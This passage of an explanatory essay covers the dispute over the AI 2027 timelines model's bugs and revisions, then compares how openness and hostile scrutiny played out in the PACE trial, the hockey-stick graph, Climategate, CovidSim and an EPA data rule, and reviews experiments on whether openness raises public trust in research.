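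The fit could not have provided much evidence in any case, because early data rarely show where an S-shaped curve levels off. The forecasters assumed a maximum near 2.0 and wrote that changing it made little difference. However, they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, and with a maximum of 1.4 the score would never reach 1.5.

titotal first wrote that the supplement had left the typed-in dates out altogether, and he called this a falsehood. In fact they were in a table in the RE-Bench section. He apologised and withdrew the charge, but still thought the write-up implied that the fitted curve had fed the simulation. His broader accusation, that parts of the write-up misrepresented the code, stayed in the article.

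The AI Futures Project denied this, writing that there were no "straight-up misrepresentations". It pointed out that the forecasters had given different dates for the same benchmark, which would be impossible if both had used the fitted curve, and that the text below the dates explained why they expected slower progress than the curve implied. It agreed that the explanation could have been much clearer and edited several passages. On the evidence, the project is right that a careful reader could have worked out that the dates were judgements, but a reader who only glanced at the graph would have thought they came from the benchmark data. The project basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from its next model.

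The forecast had also cited a shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as evidence of accelerating growth. In the same exchange, titotal replied that if older models had longer delays, the gaps between models' completion dates were wider than the gaps between their release dates, so true progress was slower. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

### The reply and the new dates

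The project had advertised payments for useful criticism before titotal wrote his critique, and it paid $500 each to him and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication, and titotal described the team as open and helpful.

In his first reply, written with Kokotajlo, Lifland said titotal's points were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that they plausibly were. The longer response in late 2025 reported how the time-horizon model's results changed with Lifland's parameters. Corrections and improvements prompted by the two critics, plus a few small ones by the team, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

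Only nine of those 27 months came from the bug that titotal had exposed. Some of the rest came from an update that Lifland dated 7 May 2025, before the critique appeared, and that update already put the median in 2029. He apologised for changing the website without announcing it. titotal had written most of his article about the April version and noticed the new one only in June, and other readers presumably missed the change too.

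The project called changes of this size normal in a young field. Its example was Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff, in which correcting some key parameters moves the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. That correction moved the date earlier, so critics don't always make such models more cautious. A shift of 27 months is also small compared with the April model's uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039. Even so, a reader who cared about 2027 in particular should have cut the model's probability for that year nearly in half.

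### Would AI 2027 have been better without its supplements?

Oliver Habryka, whose team built the AI 2027 website, wrote on LessWrong that he wondered whether it would have been better to leave out the supplements, including the timelines model. He saw them as essays explaining some of the intuitions behind the scenario. He thought almost none of the authors' beliefs came from the graph-fitting, and he wanted people to argue with the scenario instead of asking whether outsiders could validate its models.

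Another commenter replied that most people he had spoken to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story. Kokotajlo called that an overstatement and, after talking to Lifland, explained how the story and the models were related. He had set the story in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based partly on a very crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The finished models and new evidence then moved his median to 2028. By then a rewrite would have taken a lot of time, so the team kept the story's dates and noted in the first footnote that their medians were somewhat later. He added that they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

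Lifland told AXRP much the same in 2026. He said the team had used its computing forecast directly in the story and had taken the AIs' goals from its list of possible AI goals, but the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. The timelines model is therefore a check on a date the team had already chosen, and a fairly weak one, since the same people chose its parameters.

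A team member estimated that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team's acknowledgements thank hundreds of reviewers, but this member thought that almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up. The FutureSearch forecasters had, but the team mainly asked them for parameter values, and none raised titotal's objections. Readers could therefore infer a good deal from the reviewer count about how much scrutiny the scenario had received, but almost nothing about scrutiny of the model.

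The same member was surprised at how much of the serious criticism concerned the timelines model, and wished that more of it had addressed the scenario and the takeoff model. One reply suggested that a part that gets less effort will probably contain more mistakes, and that the early date made AI 2027 newsworthy. A third explanation is that the model was the easiest part to check. A critic can show that a formula gives a multiplier of 0.6 for 2022, but can't show in the same way that a fictional committee would have voted differently. A publisher's hurried calculation can therefore draw more debate than the work it was meant to support.

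The AI Futures Project argued that the model was worth publishing even if it was flawed, because readers deserved to know why the team thought 2027 plausible and other people could then improve on it. It also wrote that it would be a shame if fear of leaving something out stopped people from publishing forecasts. titotal had nothing against rough models, but he objected that the team had presented this one as rigorous research, attached it to a gripping story and promoted it on podcasts.

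In response to a similar complaint, a commenter suggested to Lifland a footnote saying that the graphs were for illustrative purposes only. Lifland thought that too strong, but agreed that readers could get the wrong impression because the supplement did not say prominently how much it relied on intuitively chosen parameters. He had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for the same failing, and he considered adding a disclaimer of his own. He hesitated because he feared that people outside his community would then dismiss a forecast he thought informative, though he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". Readers had by then had the code for eight months without this statement, which most of them needed to interpret the forecast.

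### The replacement model and the first results

On 31 December 2025 the project replaced both timelines models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did. The team attributed much of this change to lower expectations of how much AI will speed up AI research before coding is fully automated, the quantity that the interpolation bug had inflated. The new model simulates the years since 2012, so it has to reproduce the past before it forecasts the future. It accounts for diminishing returns to research and still assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, by a median of 8%. It comes with a website where readers can change the assumptions without editing code.

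The team accepted criticism of the arithmetic and the presentation. But it still thinks superexponential growth, the assumption titotal disliked most, is likely, and would now give it a probability above the original 45%.

Some people thought events had forced the team to push back its dates. Kokotajlo pointed out that his median had already moved to 2028 before publication. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that it had considered 2027 the single most likely year, and in January 2026 it added a note to the new model about how the team's forecasts had changed.

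The early results are mixed. The first came in August 2025, when METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI Futures Project calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, or about four months counting from the forecast's publication on 1 April. The four-month figure assumes that 3.2 months passed between 1 April and 7 August, but the gap is 4.2 months, which makes the doubling time about 5.3 months. This small error makes progress look closer to the forecast, and readers can spot it because the team printed the calculation in a footnote.

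A later model fits the forecast better. METR estimates the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at a little over an hour. For that date, ten months after April 2025, the forecast's exponential curve gives 70 minutes and its superexponential curve 78. The curves' values again leave out AI-assisted research, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the agreement is rough. It also can't settle the main dispute, because the two curves barely differ at that point. After 20 months they give about 5 hours and 12 hours, and after 30 months about 25 hours and 340 hours. By the time the difference becomes large, the horizons may be too long for METR's present tasks to measure.

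The AI 2027 scenario predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, which is still in the future. Its claim that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 is harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast researchers would have worked without AI.

### The same forecast without its code

If the team had published only the story and its dates, its critics would have had to argue about whether 2027 felt plausible. The table lists the faults they found and the minimum needed to find each one.

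| Fault | What a critic needed |
|---|---|
| A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months | One sentence of the write-up and the first doubling time |
| A mistaken argument from release delays | The written argument |
| Two missing data points | METR's published results |
| A curve that the model did not produce | The caption and the code, and Lifland's confirmation |
| A benchmark fit that the simulation ignored | The code, or a close comparison of the write-up's tables and graphs |
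| The interpolation bug | The code, run backwards |

Most of the damage to the forecast's reputation would therefore have happened even if only a plain description of the method had been published. *Comments on AI 2027* makes two further objections that require only such a description. One is that people who list the gaps between a benchmark and real work tend to discover more gaps once they have crossed the first ones. The other is to the forecast's assumption that computing power and algorithms would keep improving exponentially after 2028, at half the earlier rate.

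If the project had withheld its code, it would have avoided the most embarrassing finding and the charge that its write-up misdescribed its own simulation. It would also have kept a date that was, by its own assessment, at least nine months too early, until someone on the team thought to run the model backwards. The team might have done so eventually, since it found the error in its graph without help, but it had released the model without that test.

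It is much less clear that publishing the code reduced the project's readership. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and noted that the story went viral while the timelines model did not. Most visitors probably never read the supplement or learned that it had a bug. The critique mainly affected a small group of people who follow forecasts closely, some of whom were already inclined to judge the project by how it responded.

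Lifland made no correction to his all-things-considered median of 2030 during the episode. It is also close to November 2029, the time-horizon model's result after he fixed it. Perhaps his judgement had allowed for mistakes he hadn't yet found, or perhaps he was lucky. Because he published no method for the 2030 median, readers can't tell which, or learn from it how to make a better forecast.

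## Openness and hostile scrutiny in climate and epidemic modelling

titotal let the AI Futures Project check his critique for factual errors, and the project paid him for it. Researchers in politically contested fields often face critics who have no interest in improving their work. Tobacco companies, for example, attacked research on smoking for years, because the public rarely demands action while it thinks scientists disagree.

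The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop argued in a 2016 *Nature* article, *Don't let transparency damage science*, that hostile critics can use openness against researchers. Such critics can request data endlessly, re-analyse it selectively, and demand a standard of proof that no study could meet. Both psychologists support open data, and they told the blog For Better Science that *Nature*'s editors chose the title.

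### Telling scrutiny from harassment

Lewandowsky and Bishop listed ten areas in which the conduct of researchers or their critics might raise a "red flag". Red flags for critics include making personal attacks, hiding behind anonymous or fake accounts, and working outside their own expertise. Promoting work before peer review is a red flag for researchers. In *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, published on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky described the flags as a way to triage cases, not as definite criteria. He also wanted the same rules for both sides, arguing that if researchers must declare their funding and preregister their analysis plans, people who request their data should too.

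Lewandowsky found some cases hard. In principle a critic's motives shouldn't matter, because other researchers can correct a biased re-analysis, but the correction may come too late if the re-analysis has already delayed a law. Volunteers for a study of training methods may also not have agreed to let a racist organisation search their data for differences between ethnic groups. He thought that registering re-analyses in advance would help with this, and that an independent arbitrator should settle disputed requests for sensitive data, since the original researchers may have their own motives.

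The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Will transparency damage science* (2016), agreed with much of the article but not with all of its flags. He saw no reason to care who points out a wrong p-value, because anyone can recalculate it. He also objected to the flag for promoting unreviewed work. He thought a preprint that gives the full method was better than a press release for work whose method nobody has written down. He also rejected compulsory registration for re-analyses.

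Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016), all at the University of Nottingham, raised a more basic problem in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*. They complained that the article gave no evidence for its choice of flags and no way to decide where a person's expertise ends. They cited a dispute over oophorectomy, the surgical removal of the ovaries, in which doctors claimed there were no significant side effects. Women who had had the operation disagreed in online comments and proved to be right, but a flag for critics without training would have counted against them. In a letter to *Nature*, *Transparency much more complex*, they also called the article's framing simplistic and wanted the public to have a say in any rules.

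The flags are most useful for objections that readers can't check. If a critic has a record of false allegations, readers have reason to discount the next one. But once the data are public, specialists can check the calculation and learn little more from the critic's identity. The flags are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release data, because they become unnecessary once the data are released.

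### A trial whose critics raised red flags

The PACE trial shows how responses to hostile scrutiny can go wrong. Its 641 patients had chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness with no known cause. In 2011 the researchers reported that graded exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy were moderately effective. Many patients distrusted the result and asked for the anonymised data. For Better Science's *PACE trial and other clinical data sharing* (2016) reports that King's College London rejected one request, from the psychologist James Coyne, as "vexatious", saying it had an improper motive and could distress staff. Yet the university had already given anonymised data to independent scientists as part of "normal research collaboration".

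Bishop told the blog that some critics had raised several of the red flags, and that their campaign included attempts to stop the trial from happening. She wasn't surprised that the researchers doubted they would get a fair hearing. She suggested an "honest broker", a neutral group of statisticians who would agree with both sides on the necessary analyses and carry them out.

The trial's researchers eventually had to release data under freedom-of-information law. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) used the data in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* to calculate the results as the trial's 2007 protocol had specified. One member of Wilshire's team belonged to a patients' association.

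| Outcome after a year | Definition | Cognitive therapy | Graded exercise | Medical care only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | Published papers | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved | Original protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered | Published papers | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered | Original protocol | 3% to 7% in every group | | |

The change in the definition of recovery is the hardest to defend. To enter the trial, a patient had to score 65 or less out of 100 on a physical function scale. The protocol required a score of at least 85 for recovery, but the published paper required only 60. A patient could enter the trial at 65, get worse, and still meet that part of the definition.

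Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) replied for the trial's researchers in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They said the trial's oversight committees had approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data, and that a government research regulator had confirmed this. They pointed out that patients on either therapy were still about twice as likely to recover under the original definition, and that the treatments' relative effect on the main outcomes remained similar under the original scoring.

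The two sides also disagreed about statistical significance. With about 160 patients in each group, improvement rates of 20% and 10% give a p-value of roughly 0.01. The standard Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of comparisons to allow for chance findings. Wilshire's team multiplied by six, the number of comparisons in the protocol. The result, about 0.06, is not significant. Sharpe and colleagues thought two was the right number, which gives about 0.02.

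Sharpe and colleagues also complained that the re-analysis had no clear plan of its own. This is a weak objection to the choice of outcomes, because those came from the researchers' own protocol. In their reply, *Response*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) wrote that they saw a protocol as a contract, whereas the researchers treated it as a preliminary plan.

Releasing the data did not settle whether the treatments work, because patients knew which treatment they were getting and the main outcomes were their own ratings. Sharpe and colleagues answered that a third therapy did worse even though patients had found it about as credible beforehand. But cognitive therapy taught patients to interpret their symptoms differently, which could change their ratings without changing their health. The objective measures gave little support. The exercise group walked 10% to 12% further in six minutes, but neither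 therapy had a significant effect on fitness, days lost from work or benefit claims. The critics were right that the trial had departed from its protocol, which anyone who judged them by the red flags would have missed.

### The hockey stick

Climate scientists had a similar dispute over a graph of past temperatures. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. They base these estimates on how each proxy varied with temperature during the period covered by thermometers. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies into a single temperature record for the Northern Hemisphere. It showed temperatures declining slowly for about 900 years and then rising sharply in the twentieth century, a shape that gave the graph the nickname "hockey stick". A 2001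 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made it famous.

Two Canadians, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, criticized the statistics. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which replaces a large set of series with a few weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. The method normally measures each series' variation around its average over the whole period, but Mann's team measured it around the average for the recent calibration period.

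As a simplified example, suppose a series lasts 600 years, with a value of 0 for the first 500 and 1 for the last 100. Its average is 1/6, and its squared distances from that average add up to about 83. Measured instead from the average of the last 100 years, 1, they add up to 500. The series seems to vary six times as much, so it gets far more weight. Any series whose recent values differ from its earlier ones gains weight in the same way, even if the difference is due to chance.

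The US National Research Council examined the dispute in 2006 at the request of the chairman of the House of Representatives' science committee. *Statistical Background* (2006), a chapter of the council's report, describes a simulation in which the panel generated 50 random series with no common signal and centred each on its last 100 values. The first principal component still showed a trend. The panel printed its code in an appendix.

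The panel's finding on the practical effect was less damaging. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) advised against the method but found that it did not seem to unduly influence the result, because reconstructions that didn't use principal components looked similar. It gave more weight to two other criticisms:

- **Dependence on one region.** Before the sixteenth century, the reconstruction relied heavily on data from the Great Basin in the western United States.
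- **Weak validation.** Researchers set aside some of the thermometer record to test a reconstruction. One demanding test asks whether the reconstruction predicts that record better than its plain average would. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 means it does no better. A later re-run of Mann's procedure scored between 0.10 and −0.22, depending on how far back the reconstruction went.

The panel concluded that researchers had underestimated the uncertainty in the published reconstructions. The National Academies' press release for the report, *High Confidence That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), gave a different level of confidence for each claim.

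| Claim | The panel's confidence |
|---|---|
| The late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in 400 years | High |
| It was warmer than any comparable period in 1,000 years | Plausible, with less confidence before 1600 |
| The 1990s were the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in 1,000 years | Lower still |
| Any statement about average global temperature before 900 | Very little |

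Both sides found support in the report. On his blog, McIntyre wrote that the panel had endorsed his position on the statistical bias, which he said Mann's team had denied (Climate Audit's *NAS Panel Excerpts*, 2006). RealClimate (2006), a blog run by climate scientists, quoted the panel's statement that newer evidence had supported Mann's basic conclusion. Both blogs were right about the parts they chose, but a reader of only one could have concluded that the panel had either discredited the graph or fully vindicated it.

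The lack of openness also did damage. McIntyre and McKitrick (2006), in *Submission to NAS Panel on Millennial Paleoclimate Reconstructions*, complained of "pointless obstacles to replication" in the other studies cited in support of Mann's, and the panel agreed that better access to data would raise confidence in such results. Full data would have let others test the effect of the method sooner. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, tested this by rebuilding the record from 1400 to 1980 without the disputed proxies and processing steps, but their paper came out nine years after the original. A follow-up to Mann's study, *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), followed the panel's suggestions, used a much larger set of proxies, and extended the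 earlier conclusions about recent warming.

### The stolen emails

In 2009 somebody stole and published emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which compiles one of the main global temperature records. Some of the emails discussed how to avoid giving data to critics, and opponents of climate policy presented others as proof of fraud.

The university commissioned an inquiry under Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, which reported in 2010. It found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty and rigour, but concluded that they and the university had repeatedly failed to be properly open. The inquiry built its own temperature trend from public data and got a result similar to the unit's.

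Anyone applying the red flags could easily have seen the requests for information as harassment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Who "holds" the working papers of the Climategate inquiry* (2013) counts 105 requests in 2009 alone. Some probably did come from people who wanted to waste the scientists' time, but the inquiry still criticised the university's answers. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's information laws, later told the university's climate unit to release some of its weather data. When a campaigner asked for the inquiry's own working papers, a tribunal ruled that the university did not hold them and that the inquiry was not a public body that could be made to release them.

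Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues used national surveys to study how the Climategate emails affected American opinion. Trust in climate scientists fell, mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook. The emails were probably not the only cause of the wider decline in concern about climate change, because the economy and press coverage had also changed. The inquiry's verdict on the scientists' honesty came months after the accusations and probably reached fewer people.

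### CovidSim

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson used a simulation, CovidSim, to forecast the coronavirus epidemic. The team projected hundreds of thousands of deaths in Britain without measures to slow the spread, and the forecast helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown. The team had first written the code years earlier to model influenza, and nobody else could inspect it when the forecast came out. Some weeks later the team released a version tidied with help from professional software engineers.

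Critics, many of them opponents of lockdown, called the code amateurish. They found that it could give different results when run twice with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that is supposed to make a random simulation repeatable. Some argued that the government should disregard everything based on it. Defenders replied that the simulation was random by design, that the team averaged many runs, and that the differences between runs were small.

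Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the released code and obtained results close to those in the Imperial report. He did this for CODECHECK, a project in which independent people re-run the code behind a paper and certify what they could reproduce. His check showed that the report's numbers came from the model, but it couldn't show whether the model described the epidemic well.

Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined that problem in 2021 by varying the model's inputs. A small share of the inputs caused most of the variation in its predictions, and the model magnified uncertainty about them. Epidemic models are prone to this because infections grow exponentially. If infections grow by 20% a day in one run and 22% in another, the second run has about 2.7 times as many after 60 days. The forecast should therefore have had much wider error bars than readers saw. The loudest critics had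 objected to the programming style, but the more serious weakness was in the assumptions, and specialists needed months to measure it. The study did not imply that the epidemic had been harmless or that an uncontrolled one would have killed few people.

### When the detail came out, and who checked it

| Case | When outsiders got the detail | Who re-ran the work | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
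| PACE trial | About five years after publication, under legal pressure | Critics of the trial | Much lower rates of improvement and recovery; benefit still disputed |
| Hockey stick | Piecemeal, over years of dispute | Several research groups, with a review by a national panel | Held for 400 years; weaker for 1,000 |
| Stolen emails | After a theft and a regulator's ruling | The official inquiry | Temperature trend unchanged |
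| CovidSim | Weeks after the forecast had influenced policy | CODECHECK | Numbers reproduced; uncertainty much larger |

In all four cases, critics could present the late release as a sign that the researchers had something to hide. This was sometimes unfair, since old code and confidential records take time to prepare. Publishing earlier would have removed the most damaging question, which was why the researchers had not published, but it would not have prevented the attacks.

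A re-run by a trusted third party helped most when people disagreed about a calculation. CODECHECK could check whether the code produced the published numbers, and the climate panel could say whether an odd statistical choice had created the graph's shape. PACE had no independent re-run, so readers had to choose between the critics' analysis and the trial authors' rebuttal. The honest broker that Bishop suggested could at least have settled how many comparisons to correct for, but no third party could have determined from the data whether patients' ratings were biased.

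The attention a flaw received was only loosely related to its importance. The statistical bias in the hockey stick got years of attention but barely changed the result. The dependence on one region mattered more and was harder to explain in a headline. With CovidSim, too, the faults outsiders noticed first mattered less than the ones specialists found later. Early public criticism is therefore weak evidence of how serious a model's problems are, even when each complaint is accurate.

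### A rule that made openness compulsory

In January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring its staff to give less weight to studies of how pollutants affect health if the underlying data were not available for others to check. Republican lawmakers and industry groups had campaigned for years against what they called "secret science", arguing that people who pay for a regulation should be able to check the research behind it.

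Scientific societies and public-health researchers opposed the rule because many of the most important studies of air pollution rely on confidential medical records. Researchers had promised participants privacy and could not publish the data, so the agency would have had to give their findings less weight than those of studies with public data, regardless of quality. Opponents also suspected that the purpose of the rule was to discount this research, because it supported limits on pollution.

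The rule lasted only a few weeks before a federal judge in Montana threw it out in February 2021, at the new administration's request. The agency had issued it under a power to manage its own internal affairs, which did not cover a rule of this kind. The court therefore never decided whether the policy was good.

Researchers had already shown that outsiders could check such studies without making participants' records public. In the 1990s, critics demanded the data from a Harvard study that linked fine-particle air pollution to earlier deaths in six American cities. Harvard gave the confidential records to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and the motor industry. The institute chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which re-analysed the data and broadly confirmed the result in 2000.

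## How readers react to openness and to technical detail in experiments

The EPA's rule would have made officials discount studies whose data were private, and many members of the public say they care about openness too. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, 2019) reports a telephone survey of 1,253 American adults, conducted for the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2019. In the survey, 68% said that, when they decide whether to believe a finding, it matters to them that researchers share their data and methods and are fully open about how they worked. 63% said it matters whether scientists disclose who funded the work, and 55% said the same of publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

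The survey's question combined available data with complete transparency, so it is unclear which one respondents had in mind. The response rate was 7%, and the margin of error of 3.4 points doesn't account for differences between people who agree to a telephone survey and people who decline.

Other surveys give similar results. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and public trust in science*, surveyed about 500 people in Germany. According to *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, a summary by the German economics library ZBW, 64% thought it important that researchers make their materials and data available, and 74% said they trust findings more when the data are public. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2019) found that people who know more about science are more likely to say that open data raises their trust. In the most knowledgeable group,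 69% said so.

It is easy to tell an interviewer that you value openness, and most people can guess that this is the approved answer. They also rarely get a chance to apply that preference. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that people deciding whether to act on a scientific finding are not usually offered the data or code behind it.

### Experiments in which openness raised trust

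Song, Markowitz and Taylor (2022), in *Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?*, tested whether signs of openness affect how much people trust a study. In three preregistered experiments with 2,214 participants in total, they edited the abstracts of journal articles so that some described open-science practices and others did not. In all three experiments, readers rated the open research as more credible and trustworthy.

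This is good evidence that a package of open practices can raise trust when the practices are explained, but weaker evidence for any single practice. Wiechert and colleagues note that Song's team bundled preregistration with open data and materials, and that in two of the three experiments it defined these terms just before readers saw the research. Readers may have inferred from the definitions that they should trust the research more.

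After its survey, Rosman's team ran an experiment in which 588 people each read four invented abstracts that differed in whether the researchers had made their findings and data public. Openness raised trust in some comparisons but not consistently, and *The societal impact of Open Science*, a review of the field, calls the effects inconclusive. The survey, which asked people about openness, had given a clearer result.

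Some journals print badges on articles whose authors have shared data or materials or preregistered the study. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2022) tested the badges on 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Each person saw two of three versions, with earned badges, visibly unearned badges or no badges. Among student teachers and scientists, badges affected trust as the team expected. Among the public, the team found no support for the idea that earned badges raised trust compared with no badges, so most of the effect there probably came from the visibly unearned badges.

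This fits the laboratory disclosure games, in which receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent. A member of the public who sees no badge has no reason to think one is missing, but when the journal prints an empty badge, she can see that it is missing and trusts the authors less.

### Signs that readers miss

Researchers don't always notice these signs either. For *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) emailed about 9,000 academics who had published in psychology. Those who took part read about an invented study in which a large dose of caffeine made people worse at mentally rotating objects, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 9. Depending on the version, they read that the researcher had posted a detailed plan online beforehand, that a journal had reviewed and accepted the plan beforehand, or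 that the paper mentioned no earlier plan. They also read either that they had worked with the researcher before or that they had not.

The team then asked two questions to check that participants had taken this in. Of the 216 academics who had read about a plan posted online, 192 (89%) failed the check. Across all groups 68% failed, leaving 209 people, and the experiment gave no clear answer about preregistration. Inattention probably doesn't explain all the failures, since a long description of the study came between the introduction and the questions, and the team conceded that its wording may have confused people. Even so, 263 of the 545 academics who gave an opinion called preregistration and reviewed plans great and useful.

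Before the exclusions, trust averaged about 5.3 on a nine-point scale for the study with a plan posted online and 4.9 for the study with none, across familiar and unfamiliar authors. This difference hints at an effect, but the team's own analysis of the full sample did not favour one. Any effect is probably small, about half a point.

Readers sometimes hear about openness only because research has gone wrong. Wingen and colleagues found in 2020 that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its studies had failed to replicate, and that telling them about reforms such as open data did not restore their trust. Anvari and Lakens found in 2018 that information about questionable research practices also lowered trust. Both results concern trust in a whole discipline, and a reader who trusts a discipline less can still prefer an open study to a closed one.

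In one such experiment, people trusted psychology less after reading about proposed reforms. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) discuss several possible reasons in *No harm in being self-corrective*. Participants may have been surprised that the reforms were not already normal practice, or may have thought them too weak. The text about reforms also opened with failed replications, while the comparison texts opened with the history of psychology, so the failed replications may have lowered trust instead of the reforms. Failed replications do not always lower trust, though. In *Facets of Trust in Science*, a survey of 564 Austrians, people could still see researchers as ethical and competent when their results were inconsistent.

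### Sample size persuades, preregistration doesn't

Wiechert and colleagues tested preregistration separately from other signs of quality. They recruited 400 people online, half of them with doctorates, and asked them to imagine being jurors. In one case, police had questioned a suspected drug dealer's 16-year-old son, who at first stayed silent but then confirmed his parent's involvement. The defence lawyer cited research showing that suggestive questions make witnesses less accurate.

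Participants read several such cases, in which the summary described research on either about 10 or about 1,000 people. For half of the participants, the summary also varied in whether it mentioned preregistration. For the other half, it varied in whether it described a first study, a replication, or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. After each case, participants rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales.

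| Change in the research summary | Gain in confidence, people with doctorates | Gain in confidence, other people |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 participants instead of about 10 | 27 and 23 points | 16 and 10 points |
| Preregistration mentioned instead of not mentioned | 3 points, inconclusive | None |
| Replication instead of a first study | 5 points | None |
| Meta-analysis instead of a first study | 7 points | None |

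Each group has two figures for sample size because both halves of the study varied it. The contrast between 10 and 1,000 people is extreme, so a realistic difference would matter less. In an experiment by Bottesini and colleagues with 181 science journalists, larger samples also raised confidence by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale.

The evidence that preregistration had no effect is stronger for laypeople than for people with doctorates. The team used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. For laypeople, the results were about 12 times as probable if preregistration had no effect as if it had one. For people with doctorates the ratio was below 3, so a small effect remains possible. Participants had a good opportunity to notice the difference, because each saw both versions after passing a test on a glossary of the terms.

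Whether readers were wrong to ignore preregistration depends on how much it strengthens the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a new drug has a 50% chance of working. An effective drug shows a significant benefit on its main outcome in 80% of trials, and a useless one does so in 2.5%. If the researchers fixed the main outcome in advance, a positive result should raise her belief that the drug works to 97%. If they could choose the best of 12 independent outcomes afterwards, a useless drug would show a significant benefit on at least one of them 26% of the time. A positive result should then raise her belief only to about 79%, even if an effective drug always succeeds on some outcome.

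In this example, preregistration should raise belief by 18 points, but the laypeople gave it no credit. The calculation assumes that researchers follow their plans, however, and the evidence that preregistration improves published psychology is mixed. A reader who expects vague plans and undeclared changes is right to give the label little credit. The summaries in the experiment did not describe the plan, so participants could not check whether it was good.

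None of these cues affected the verdicts. Average guilt ratings stayed between 45 and 50 out of 100, and people who trusted the research more were no more likely to think the suspect innocent. Their response was partly reasonable, since a general finding about suggestive questions doesn't show whether one boy was wrong. The design may also have hidden an effect, because the research always favoured the suspect and no other evidence contradicted it. Still, Wiechert and colleagues describe similar results from studies of real legal roles. In one, attorneys noticed when an expert had used a less reliable test, but this did not change whether they would challenge the evidence. In another, training made jurors better at judging forensic testimony but did not change their verdicts.

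### Admitting a weakness

Publishing a method usually means publishing its limits, and researchers may fear that this will make readers trust them less. Altenmüller and colleagues tested this by showing Germans an invented interview with a psychologist about one of his past studies. In one version he called his findings preliminary and said he had some doubts about them. In another he called them definite and said he had no doubts. In a neutral version he didn't raise the subject. The team analysed 288 participants' ratings of him on scales from 1 to 6.

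| What readers rated | He denied having doubts | He didn't mention doubts | He admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Readers penalised overconfidence, but they did not rate researchers who admitted doubts significantly differently from those who did not mention them. A researcher who stayed silent would therefore have lost nothing and gained little with these readers by admitting his doubts. The team recruited mostly through university mailing lists, and nine in ten participants were students or graduates. Participants rated the credibility of the researcher's future work, not of the study he doubted, so a reader could have rated him highly while no longer believing that study.

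Altenmüller's team also tested promises in their first experiment, with 337 people. The psychologist described reforms such as open data and then said he would adopt none, some or many of them. Credibility ratings were about 2.9 when he refused and about 4.2 or 4.3 when he promised to adopt some or many. If readers reward small and large promises about equally, a publisher has little reason to make a large one. Participants also could not see whether the psychologist kept his promise.

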